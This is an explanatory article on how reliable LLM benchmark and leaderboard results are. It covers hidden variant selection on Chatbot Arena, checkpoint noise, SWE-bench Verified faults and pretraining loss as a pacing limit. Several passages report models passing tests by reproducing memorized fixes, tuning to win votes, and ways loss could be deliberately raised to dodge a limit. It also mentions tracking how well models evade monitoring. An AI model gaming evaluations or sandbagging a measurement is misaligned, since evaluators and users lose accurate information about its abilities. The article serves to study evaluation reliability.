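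In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) compared 394 pairs of adjacent models from different developers on the first version of the same leaderboard. For each pair, they divided the gap in score by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that luck alone would produce. By the usual standard, a lead counts as real only if this ratio exceeds about 1.64. The median was 0.17, and only 3 of the 394 pairs passed. A list of almost 400 models is bound to have small gaps between neighbours, so the leaderboard may still be useful for comparing the 10th model with the 200th.

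### Entrants that nobody sees

These estimates count only the entries on the leaderboard. A developer may have privately tested many variants of a model, perhaps 27, and submitted only the best. The more variants it tested, the larger a lead has to be before luck stops being a good explanation.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tries. With one try and a 5% risk, the lead has to be at least 1.64 standard errors. With 27 tries, the risk allowed for each falls to 0.19%, and the lead has to be at least 2.90 standard errors. This threshold is too strict if the variants resemble each other, because similar models tend to be lucky on the same questions. If all 27 models were identical and gave identical answers, the developer would have had only one try.

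Yang and Chen calculated that, in the scenarios they considered, 27 related variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, which puts the bar between about 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors. Since outsiders don't know how many variants there were, they also calculated how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand.

The first-place lead on the old leaderboard was 2.61 standard errors. By the most careful calculation, it would hold up after correcting for as many as eight hidden variants if the scores of every pair of variants correlated at 0.56 or more. For 27 variants, the correlation would have to be at least 0.85. One lead on the newer leaderboard, at 3.01 standard errors, held up under every version of the correction for 27 variants. A lead that doesn't hold up doesn't show that the developer tested anything in secret, or that its model is no better than the next-ranked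 model.

The correlation is hard to determine even for variants that researchers train themselves. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 mathematics problems. Across all the questions, the variants' answers correlated at about 0.90. But the leaderboard gives the two tests equal weight, so luck on the shorter test affects the average far more. The variants agreed less on the mathematics problems, and their correlation on the average score was therefore only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated whole subjects in the general-knowledge test, instead of single questions, as the units drawn by chance. The allowance for hidden variants therefore depends on a correlation that outsiders can't observe and that insiders could reasonably calculate in different ways.

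### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard whose operators later called it LMArena and now just Arena. It has no fixed set of questions. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, on a scale like the one used in chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

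A model rated 10 points higher than its opponent should win about 51% of the votes, and one rated 100 points higher should win 64%. The top models' ratings can be very close. Huang, Shen and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model comes first. They searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so removing the same number at random would be much less likely to change the top model.

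Developers could also test unreleased models on the site under made-up names. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests, alongside more than 400 public models. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of votes from January to March 2025 and traced the private models to their makers. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and no academic laboratory had any. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

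Several of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they say that their experience of submitting models prompted the study. They argue that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena, which operates the site, disputes this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025.

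### A gain of 11 points or 100

The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the highest rating as they added more. They put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

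Most of this difference comes from what each side assumes about the variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note behind the operators' reply, describes a simulation of identical submissions, so any gain must be luck. Singh and colleagues also let the variants differ in true quality, so their gain includes the benefit of finding a model that voters prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that their result depends entirely on how much variation in quality they chose.

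A rough calculation supports the operators' figure for luck alone. Over 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, chance typically shifts the share of wins by about 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points. The luckiest of 50 identical models should therefore gain about 14 points, close to the operators' 11. With only 1,000 votes, the gain would be about 25 points.

Real differences between the variants change the amount of inflation. The next table, in rating points, applies the formulas from the ten-checkpoint example to 27 variants, with 6 points of luck in each rating.

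| Standard deviation of true ratings | Best variant's lead over the average | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| 30 | 61 | 59 | 2 |

The more the variants truly differ, the more the developer gains by testing them, and the smaller the share of that gain that is luck. So each side could be right about the quantity it measured. Gaining 50 points from 20 variants would require their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Outsiders can't check whether that spread is realistic because the losing variants' ratings are private.

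Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model to the site twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The operators replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. A 17-point difference is indeed about what chance would produce, but a developer who published only the higher rating would still benefit from that chance. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. That difference is about twice what chance would typically produce, so part of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

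LMArena regards the real part of the gain as a service, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. This is fair to the developer and its customers, who get a model that voters prefer, but less fair to a competitor who enters only once. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its maker could pick the best of several variants. The published ratings might then be accurate for both models and still mislead anyone who used them to compare the two companies' work in general.

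As the operators say, new votes remove the part of the excess that is due to luck. If 3,000 new votes are added to the 3,000 used to select the variant, an 11-point excess shrinks to about 5 or 6 points. But developers announce a model's rating at launch, when the excess is largest.

### Gains that new votes don't remove

A model can also become better at winning votes without becoming much better at other tasks. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that the result isn't reliable evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge. That objection weakens the experiment as evidence about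 the leaderboard, but it doesn't explain why the improvement didn't carry over to other tasks.

Llama 4 is a clearer case. When Meta released the models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, slightly below Google's best model, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. That rating belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and often included emoticons. It ranked second, or fifth when the leaderboard site adjusted for style. The standard version, which the site tested a few days later, ranked 32nd.

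The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. Meta had acknowledged that the version was experimental, and it denied training on test questions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

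Luck can't explain much of the fall from 2nd to 32nd, because the two ratings belong to different models. Thousands of new votes for the experimental model would have confirmed that voters liked it. The fall is therefore a poor measure of what private testing can achieve, though it is sometimes taken as one. The Decoder notes that many models on the list had nearly the same rating, so the difference in quality may be smaller than 30 places suggests. How much Meta gained from choosing among its 27 variants remains unknown.

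### The Arena's rules now

After the dispute, the operators promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models at once, they would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 30, is broader but less exact. It treats the rating of any model that its developer first tested anonymously as preliminary until it has "enough" new votes, without giving a number.

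Developers may still test as many variants before a release as the site has capacity for. The site requires at least 1,000 votes for each variant and shares the results only with the developer, who may withdraw a variant at any time. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, perhaps three variants at once, and for the permanent publication of every result, but the operators have adopted neither proposal.

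The rules address the Llama 4 case more directly. A developer can now have a model listed shortly before its general release if it confirms in writing that the tested model and the released one are identical. If they differ, the site removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be a newer copy of the policy, keeps these rules and also requires the model to be available worldwide.

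Marking early ratings as preliminary addresses luck, and the written confirmation addresses substituted models. But readers still can't find out how many variants a developer tested, so they can't judge whether a lead could have come from picking the best of many. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for that number and for a record showing that they settled on the list of candidates before seeing any scores.

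## How reliable is a score for choosing between checkpoints or training runs?

A developer choosing among its own checkpoints knows how many candidates there are and can repeat any test as often as its budget allows. Researchers can therefore separately measure several kinds of luck in a score: which questions the test contains, which answers the model happens to give, which random choices went into the training run, and when the developer saved the checkpoint.

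### Luck in the questions and in the answers

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the random choice of questions. The variances of the two add up to the total variance.

Suppose two models both average 50% on mathematics tests of 30 questions. On a given test, the steady model always solves the same 15 questions and fails the rest, while the erratic model has an even chance of solving each question. If they retake that test, the steady model gets the same score, while the erratic model's score typically shifts by about 9 points. On 30 new questions, both scores typically shift by about 9 points. Repeating the same test therefore captures all the noise in the erratic model's score but misses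 the noise in the steady model's score, which comes from the choice of questions.

Charts of a model's score during training have the same limitation, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. One run can score higher than another at every step just because those questions happen to suit it.

When two models take the same test, randomness in their answers (prediction noise) usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions (data noise), because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that data noise was typically less than half as large as prediction noise. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth as large. This helps developers, because they can reduce prediction noise by asking each question many times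 and averaging the results, whereas reducing data noise requires new questions.

The table shows how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The gap is the smallest difference in score that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| How the two models are compared | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Overall scores, one answer per question | 11 points |
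| Overall scores, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Question by question, one answer each | 8 points |
| Question by question, many answers averaged | 2–4 points |

Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, and one led at every step. Its lead was indistinguishable from noise when he compared overall scores, but it was 1.7 standard errors when he compared the runs question by question. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors. That is strong evidence that the leading run was better, but a developer can't use it to choose which of the five checkpoints to release.

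Wang also gives a rule of thumb for models that answer each question once. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of one model's score. At 75% accuracy on 500 questions, that is 1.9 points, so a lead has to be about 3.8 points to count as significant.

The rule implies that two models' results correlate at about 0.5. The earlier example with ten checkpoints assumed 0.8, and at 0.5 the reliability of the differences would fall from 0.57 to 0.35. Results from neighbouring checkpoints should correlate more strongly than results from different companies' models, but with one answer per question, even the same checkpoint will often get different results when tested twice.

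### Luck in the training run

Training starts from random weights and uses documents in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and a different seed produces a different model from the same recipe. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used about 23,000 chip-hours to train 20 models with 1 billion parameters (weights) each. Ten differed only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of their data. A laboratory is unlikely to train 20 versions of a model like Soofi S, for which one full run took 253,000 chip-hours.

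A measure that takes less compute is how much the score moves between the last few checkpoints of one run. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores for the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points. Benchmarks whose scores moved a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between seeds. Movement between checkpoints explained 82% of the variation in seed noise across benchmarks, and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. This measure can identify noisy benchmarks, but the different kinds of noise may not be equally large, so a developer who looks only at neighbouring checkpoints could still underestimate how much a new seed would change the result.

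The next table gives the noise for two sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Noise is the standard deviation of the last 30 checkpoints' scores. Spread is the gap between the best and worst scores among at least eight models trained with about as much computation as the larger OLMo model. The table shows both as percentages of the average score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Noise, 1.5 billion parameters | Noise, 32 billion | Spread, 32 billion |
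|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 1.0% | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| ARC Challenge | School science | 2.1% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 12.4% | 3.7% | 11.7% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 15.3% | 2.4% | 16.0% |

For a large model that solves half of HumanEval, noise of 3.7% of its score is about 1.9 points, or three problems. The best and worst comparable models differ by only about three times that amount. HumanEval can tell very different models apart, but it is little help in comparing two late checkpoints of one run.

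Whether this movement counts as luck depends on what the developer is choosing. If it releases the checkpoint it tested, part of a high score is real, because those weights may solve a few more problems and will keep solving them. If it is judging the training recipe, all of the movement is luck, because the next run won't pass through the same weights. A football team gets the player it scouted, but a developer choosing a recipe is like a team that picks a college because of one graduate and then gets a different graduate.

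### How well small runs predict large ones

Laboratories often use small training runs to choose the recipe for a large one, as Droste and colleagues did for Soofi S. This is the closest thing in AI development to forecasting a professional career from college play. To check its forecasts, a laboratory would also have to do large runs with the recipes it rejected, which it has little reason to pay for.

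For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 different collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to a modest 1 billion parameters, and saved more than 30,000 checkpoints. Across the 300 possible pairs of collections, they counted how often the one that did better in a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters. A coin toss would be right half the time. They tested every collection at 1 billion parameters, even the worst, so range restriction doesn't distort the result as it does in draft research.

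Heineman and colleagues used the same models to compare 30 benchmarks. The table shows how often results from models with 150 million parameters put a pair of recipes in the right order. The middle column ranks the models by their ordinary scores, and the last column ranks them by the probability they gave to the correct answer, whether or not they would have produced it.

| Benchmark | Ordinary score | Probability of the correct answer |
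|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% |
| HumanEval | 74% | 96% |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 55% | 80% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 77% |
| Average of all 30 benchmarks | 77% | 84% |

On GSM8K, ordinary scores did no better than chance. Small models solve hardly any of the problems, so their scores are all close to zero and their order is random. The models can still differ in the probability they assign to the correct solution, and that difference carries over to larger models.

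If small-scale results rank 80% of pairs correctly, a laboratory that picks the top recipe among 25 small models will probably miss the best large-scale recipe but still get a good one. If results at both scales follow bell curves, 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. By a rough calculation, the small-scale winner would then also be the best at the large scale a little over 40% of the time, rather than 80%. On average, its lead over the average recipe at the large scale would be about 81% of the best recipe's lead.

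That correlation is higher than the 0.57 between quarterbacks' draft positions and their passer ratings in Boone and colleagues' sample, although that sample included only quarterbacks who reached the league. Predicting from the small models was also easier than scouting, because the test was the same at both scales, while a college player moves up to a harder game.

Forecasts get worse as the gap in size between the small models and the target models grows. With targets of 1 billion parameters, and again using the probability of the correct answer, the 30-benchmark average ordered 84% of pairs correctly when the small models had 150 million parameters, but only 69% when they had 60 million. With HellaSwag alone, the share fell only from 95% to 92%, so a single good benchmark can be a better guide than a broad average. Today's leading models are far larger than these targets, and laboratories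 often forecast across wider gaps.

The ratio of spread to noise best predicted a benchmark's usefulness, explaining 63% of the variation in how often the benchmark ordered pairs correctly. Neither spread nor noise alone predicted much, and adding questions helped less than one might expect. A 1,000-question sample of ARC Easy ordered recipes better than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as long. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios improved MMLU's accuracy at ordering pairs by 2.6 percentage points. Other researchers had found wrongly marked questions in many of the subjects with poor ratios.

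Some laboratories try to forecast the large model's actual score by fitting a curve to the results of several small models. Heineman and colleagues did this for an OLMo model with 13 billion parameters. With ordinary scores, the forecast missed the 30-benchmark average by 2.3% of its value and GSM8K by 39%. Switching to the probability of the correct answer reduced these errors to 0.4% and 6%. The large model's score varies between checkpoints, so an error smaller than that variation is partly due to luck.

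### One test, hundreds of choices

A laboratory may use the same benchmark to choose its data, then its settings, then its checkpoint, and repeat this for the next model. Each choice can depend on the results of earlier ones, which makes the problem worse than it is when picking the best of many independent candidates.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much choosing by score can inflate a result. Suppose someone submits 400 sheets of random guesses to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The luckiest sheet will score about 55%. But if the guesser keeps the sheets that scored above 50% and answers each question by majority vote among them, the combined sheet will score about 64%. On new questions, the guesser would still get about 50%. The combined sheet scores higher on the original test because the guesser used the scores to get information about its answers without seeing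 them.

Their remedy is to announce a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so that developers learn nothing from small, lucky gains. Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed another in *The reusable holdout*. An algorithm compares each model's score on its training data with its score on the held-out test, and shows the developer the held-out score, with some random noise added, only if the two differ noticeably. Both methods keep a test reliable for far more choices.

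These results describe what could happen in the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) studied two image-recognition benchmarks after years of heavy use. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Each point gained on the old test went with more than a point gained on the new one, whereas gains should have shrunk if developers had been fitting their models to the old test. The researchers think accuracy fell because the new images were probably slightly harder.

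The damage may have been mild partly because researchers weren't trying to extract the answers. Their models also tend to make the same mistakes, so they count as fewer independent tries. And these test sets were large. The ImageNet set has 50,000 images, while the developers in *VibeTraining-Bench* used 50 tasks to decide which blended models to keep. With a thousandth as many questions, chance affects a score about 32 times as much.

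The effect of reusing a test is harder to isolate with language models, because the test questions may also be in the training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the originals, while the strongest models of the time showed little drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the original questions tended to drop more, which suggests that the drop came more from training data than from repeated selection. This doesn't rule out an effect of selection on a developer's own tests, since nobody has shown that a small internal test remains as reliable after repeated use as ImageNet did.

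### What laboratories disclose about their choices

Developers of open models have published the fullest accounts, such as Droste and colleagues' report on Soofi S. The Allen Institute's researchers released the results behind their noise estimates, including scores for the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 in four sizes. Readers can use these to see how much the final model's score might have differed if training had stopped a little earlier.

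Some developers publish margins of error without saying how they chose between checkpoints or training runs. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives margins of about 7 points either way for HumanEval. Judged by those margins, two models have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and Wang points out that many of the differences in the report are smaller than that. A question-by-question comparison might have confirmed some of them.

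The largest commercial laboratories publish long lists of scores for the models they release, but they rarely say how many checkpoints they compared, which tests they used to choose, or how close the runner-up's scores were.

### Prediction loss as a yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI disclosed its record of pretraining loss, which laboratories usually keep private, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

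Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity. He also wants them to agree on safety limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Loss is a useful measurement because every token of the test text contributes to it and it shows progress even in models too weak to solve any problems. The probability of the correct answer, which worked well in the small-run forecasts, is loss measured on a benchmark's answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he disagreed about using it alone as the basis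 for a limit.

His main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3 in the same way and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

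Loss can fail to reflect large improvements in a model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Someone choosing between those two models by loss would have seen almost no reason to prefer either. Pretraining improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

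Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to game. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a high one, and it is easier to make a model look worse than to make it better. According to 凤凰网科技, he argues that changes in training could raise the measured loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite.

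An auditor would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it is unclear whether a developer is cheating, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once or dividing text into tokens in an unusual way. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a suspect model to check for hidden abilities. They still favour the proposal because they expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the rules.

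Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their loss figures. Mowshowitz points out that loss depends on the data a company uses and on how it divides text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve much of this with a shared set of test text. The problem hardly arises when a laboratory compares two of its own runs using the same tokenizer and test text. In that case, the laboratory also has no reason to make a model look worse than it is.

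Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against people's intentions. It is uncertain how much capability companies could gain that way. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still rose about half as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%) as it did among the best such models overall. Ivanov considers it far from certain that the same holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Kaplan would therefore also track the abilities of fully trained models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

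## Does a higher benchmark score mean better work in use?

A developer can remove most of the luck from a score by using enough questions and repeated tries. The score may still be a poor guide to the quality users care about, because candidates can prepare for a test and a test can misgrade both good and bad work.

### Training for the test

Football prospects openly train for months after the college season to get the best possible results at the combine, and coaching them has become a multimillion-dollar industry, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Is the 40-yard dash becoming obsolete at the NFL combine?*. In Sports Illustrated's *Is it true that you can’t teach speed?* (2017), the trainer Geir Gudmundsen said he hoped to take as much as 0.2 seconds off a player's 40-yard dash in six to eight weeks, which is worth about two yards at the finish line. Much of the gain, he said, comes from technique,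 such as the stance and the start, which do little for a receiver's play.

There is little research on these programs. Lee, VanDusseldorp and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of a 6-week NFL draft preparation training program*, tested 17 college players before and after six weeks of training and found no significant change in the power, force or speed of their jumps. They concluded that the program had no effect, but average peak power rose by 10%, and a study of 17 people can easily miss a real gain of that size. Sterne, Okpalaoka and colleagues (2025), in *Biomechanics over body composition*, studied 39 prospects at another six-week camp. Of the four measures they tracked, only the change in how long each foot stayed on the ground was clearly related to 40-yard times. Neither study followed the players into games, so we don't know how much of a coached improvement carries over to them.

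Mental tests may be harder to coach people for. The head of the company behind the Wonderlic, who has an obvious interest in defending the test, told Bleacher Report that a few practice tests might help people get used to the 12-minute limit but wouldn't raise their IQ.

Coaching for draft tests misleads teams when some players have better trainers than others. It can also improve performance in games, since a player who becomes faster in training may be faster in games too. Similarly, training a model on programming problems to raise its programming score can make the score misleading, but it can also make the model better at programming. How far the improvement extends beyond the test determines whether the developer is cheating or simply teaching the model to program.

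### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for Chatbot Arena's voters, an extreme case of preparing for a test's format. Memorized answers and faulty grading are harder for outsiders to notice. Both damaged SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that Xu and colleagues used in their study of leaderboard luck.

Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in a public software project. The model receives the report and the code from before programmers fixed it, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI made this version in 2024 because many problems in the original SWE-bench were unfair. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

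Even this selection contained many faulty problems, as OpenAI reported two years later in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4%. Faulty tests are most likely among problems that models often fail, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the rest would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement to show.

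Most of the faults caused the tests to reject correct work. In one problem, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

A model can pass such tests by reproducing the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the problems, over up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word,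 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact line numbers of a change when given only the problem's ID.

The two faults make each other worse because a model that works from the description fails an unfair test, while one that remembers the answer passes. Near the top of the scale, a model can therefore gain points from memory that it couldn't gain from programming skill. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6 points by which the record had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI showed that models remembered some problems but didn't measure how many points they gained from it, so this doesn't prove that the rise came from memory. Still, nobody could tell whether a small gain came from skill or memory. The problem may also affect choices between checkpoints of one run, since a later checkpoint has had more chances to memorize any test problems in the training data.

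OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, solving every sound task and no broken ones would give a score of about 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that could accept an incomplete fix, rather than tests that rejected correct work. The engineers judged such weak tests to be the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

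Opinions of SWE-bench Verified changed slowly. Epoch AI, a research organization, once described the benchmark's error rate as "relatively low", but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A software project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into the shared code. They need a change to pass the tests, but they also care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

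The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided each model's merge rate by it. Even after this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without it, and the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

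The models may still be capable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a fix after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and later models may do better.

A developer choosing between models needs to know whether models with higher scores write more mergeable code, even if every score is too high. METR's data suggest that this depends on the size of the gap between the scores. The table shows how many of the 95 problems each Claude model solved according to the tests, and what METR found when comparing it with the previous model.

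| Model | Fixes that passed the tests | Compared with the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more fixes acceptable to maintainers |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | Hardly any more acceptable fixes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | Mainly better code quality |

The amount of acceptable work increased greatly as the score rose from 30 to 51. It barely increased from 51 to 60, because most of the additional fixes worked but were badly written. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed on 61 problems, about the same as the two best Claude models, but METR found its code quality substantially worse. Someone choosing among those three by test score would have missed the main difference between them.

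METR also found that merge rates improved about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is much weaker, because the estimate fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that held the record when released.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' judgment into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change, and a solution with any of these faults scores zero. If the model writes tests, for example, they must fail on the original, broken code, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. To test the grading, the maintainer who built each task also writes a deliberately bad solution, which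 should fail, and an unusual but valid one, which should pass.

Some of these judgments are debatable. One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program printed the correct output, but the solution failed. The maintainer's reason was that a later change to the function would not affect the remaining lines. Another maintainer might have accepted the solution, just as METR's maintainers disagreed with about a third of their projects' past decisions. A grader that closely follows one expert's standards may partly measure that expert's taste.

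Trials of working programmers come even closer to what a buyer cares about. In 2025, METR reported that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The difference between test scores and merge rates makes this less surprising. Suppose a fix takes an hour by hand, and getting one from an AI and reviewing it takes 20 minutes. If half of the AI's fixes are usable and the programmer has to write the rest by hand, the average time per fix is 20 + 30 = 50 minutes, which saves 10 minutes. If only a quarter are usable, the average is 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, which is 5 minutes slower than working by hand. Today's models are much stronger, so the trial is weak evidence of how much time they save, but it is still a good example of how a model with a respectable score can slow down work.

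### Right once or right every time

Someone who uses a model for the same job a thousand times needs it to succeed nearly every time, but most benchmarks report the average success rate on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

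To get full credit for a family, a model has to be right on four tries at each of the four questions, or 16 answers in a row. Kelly and colleagues estimate the chance of this from the six tries. If a model got a question right *c* times, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. This equals 1 if all six answers were right, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were, and zero otherwise. The family's score is the product of the four results, so one wrong answer among 24 cuts it to a third.

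| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
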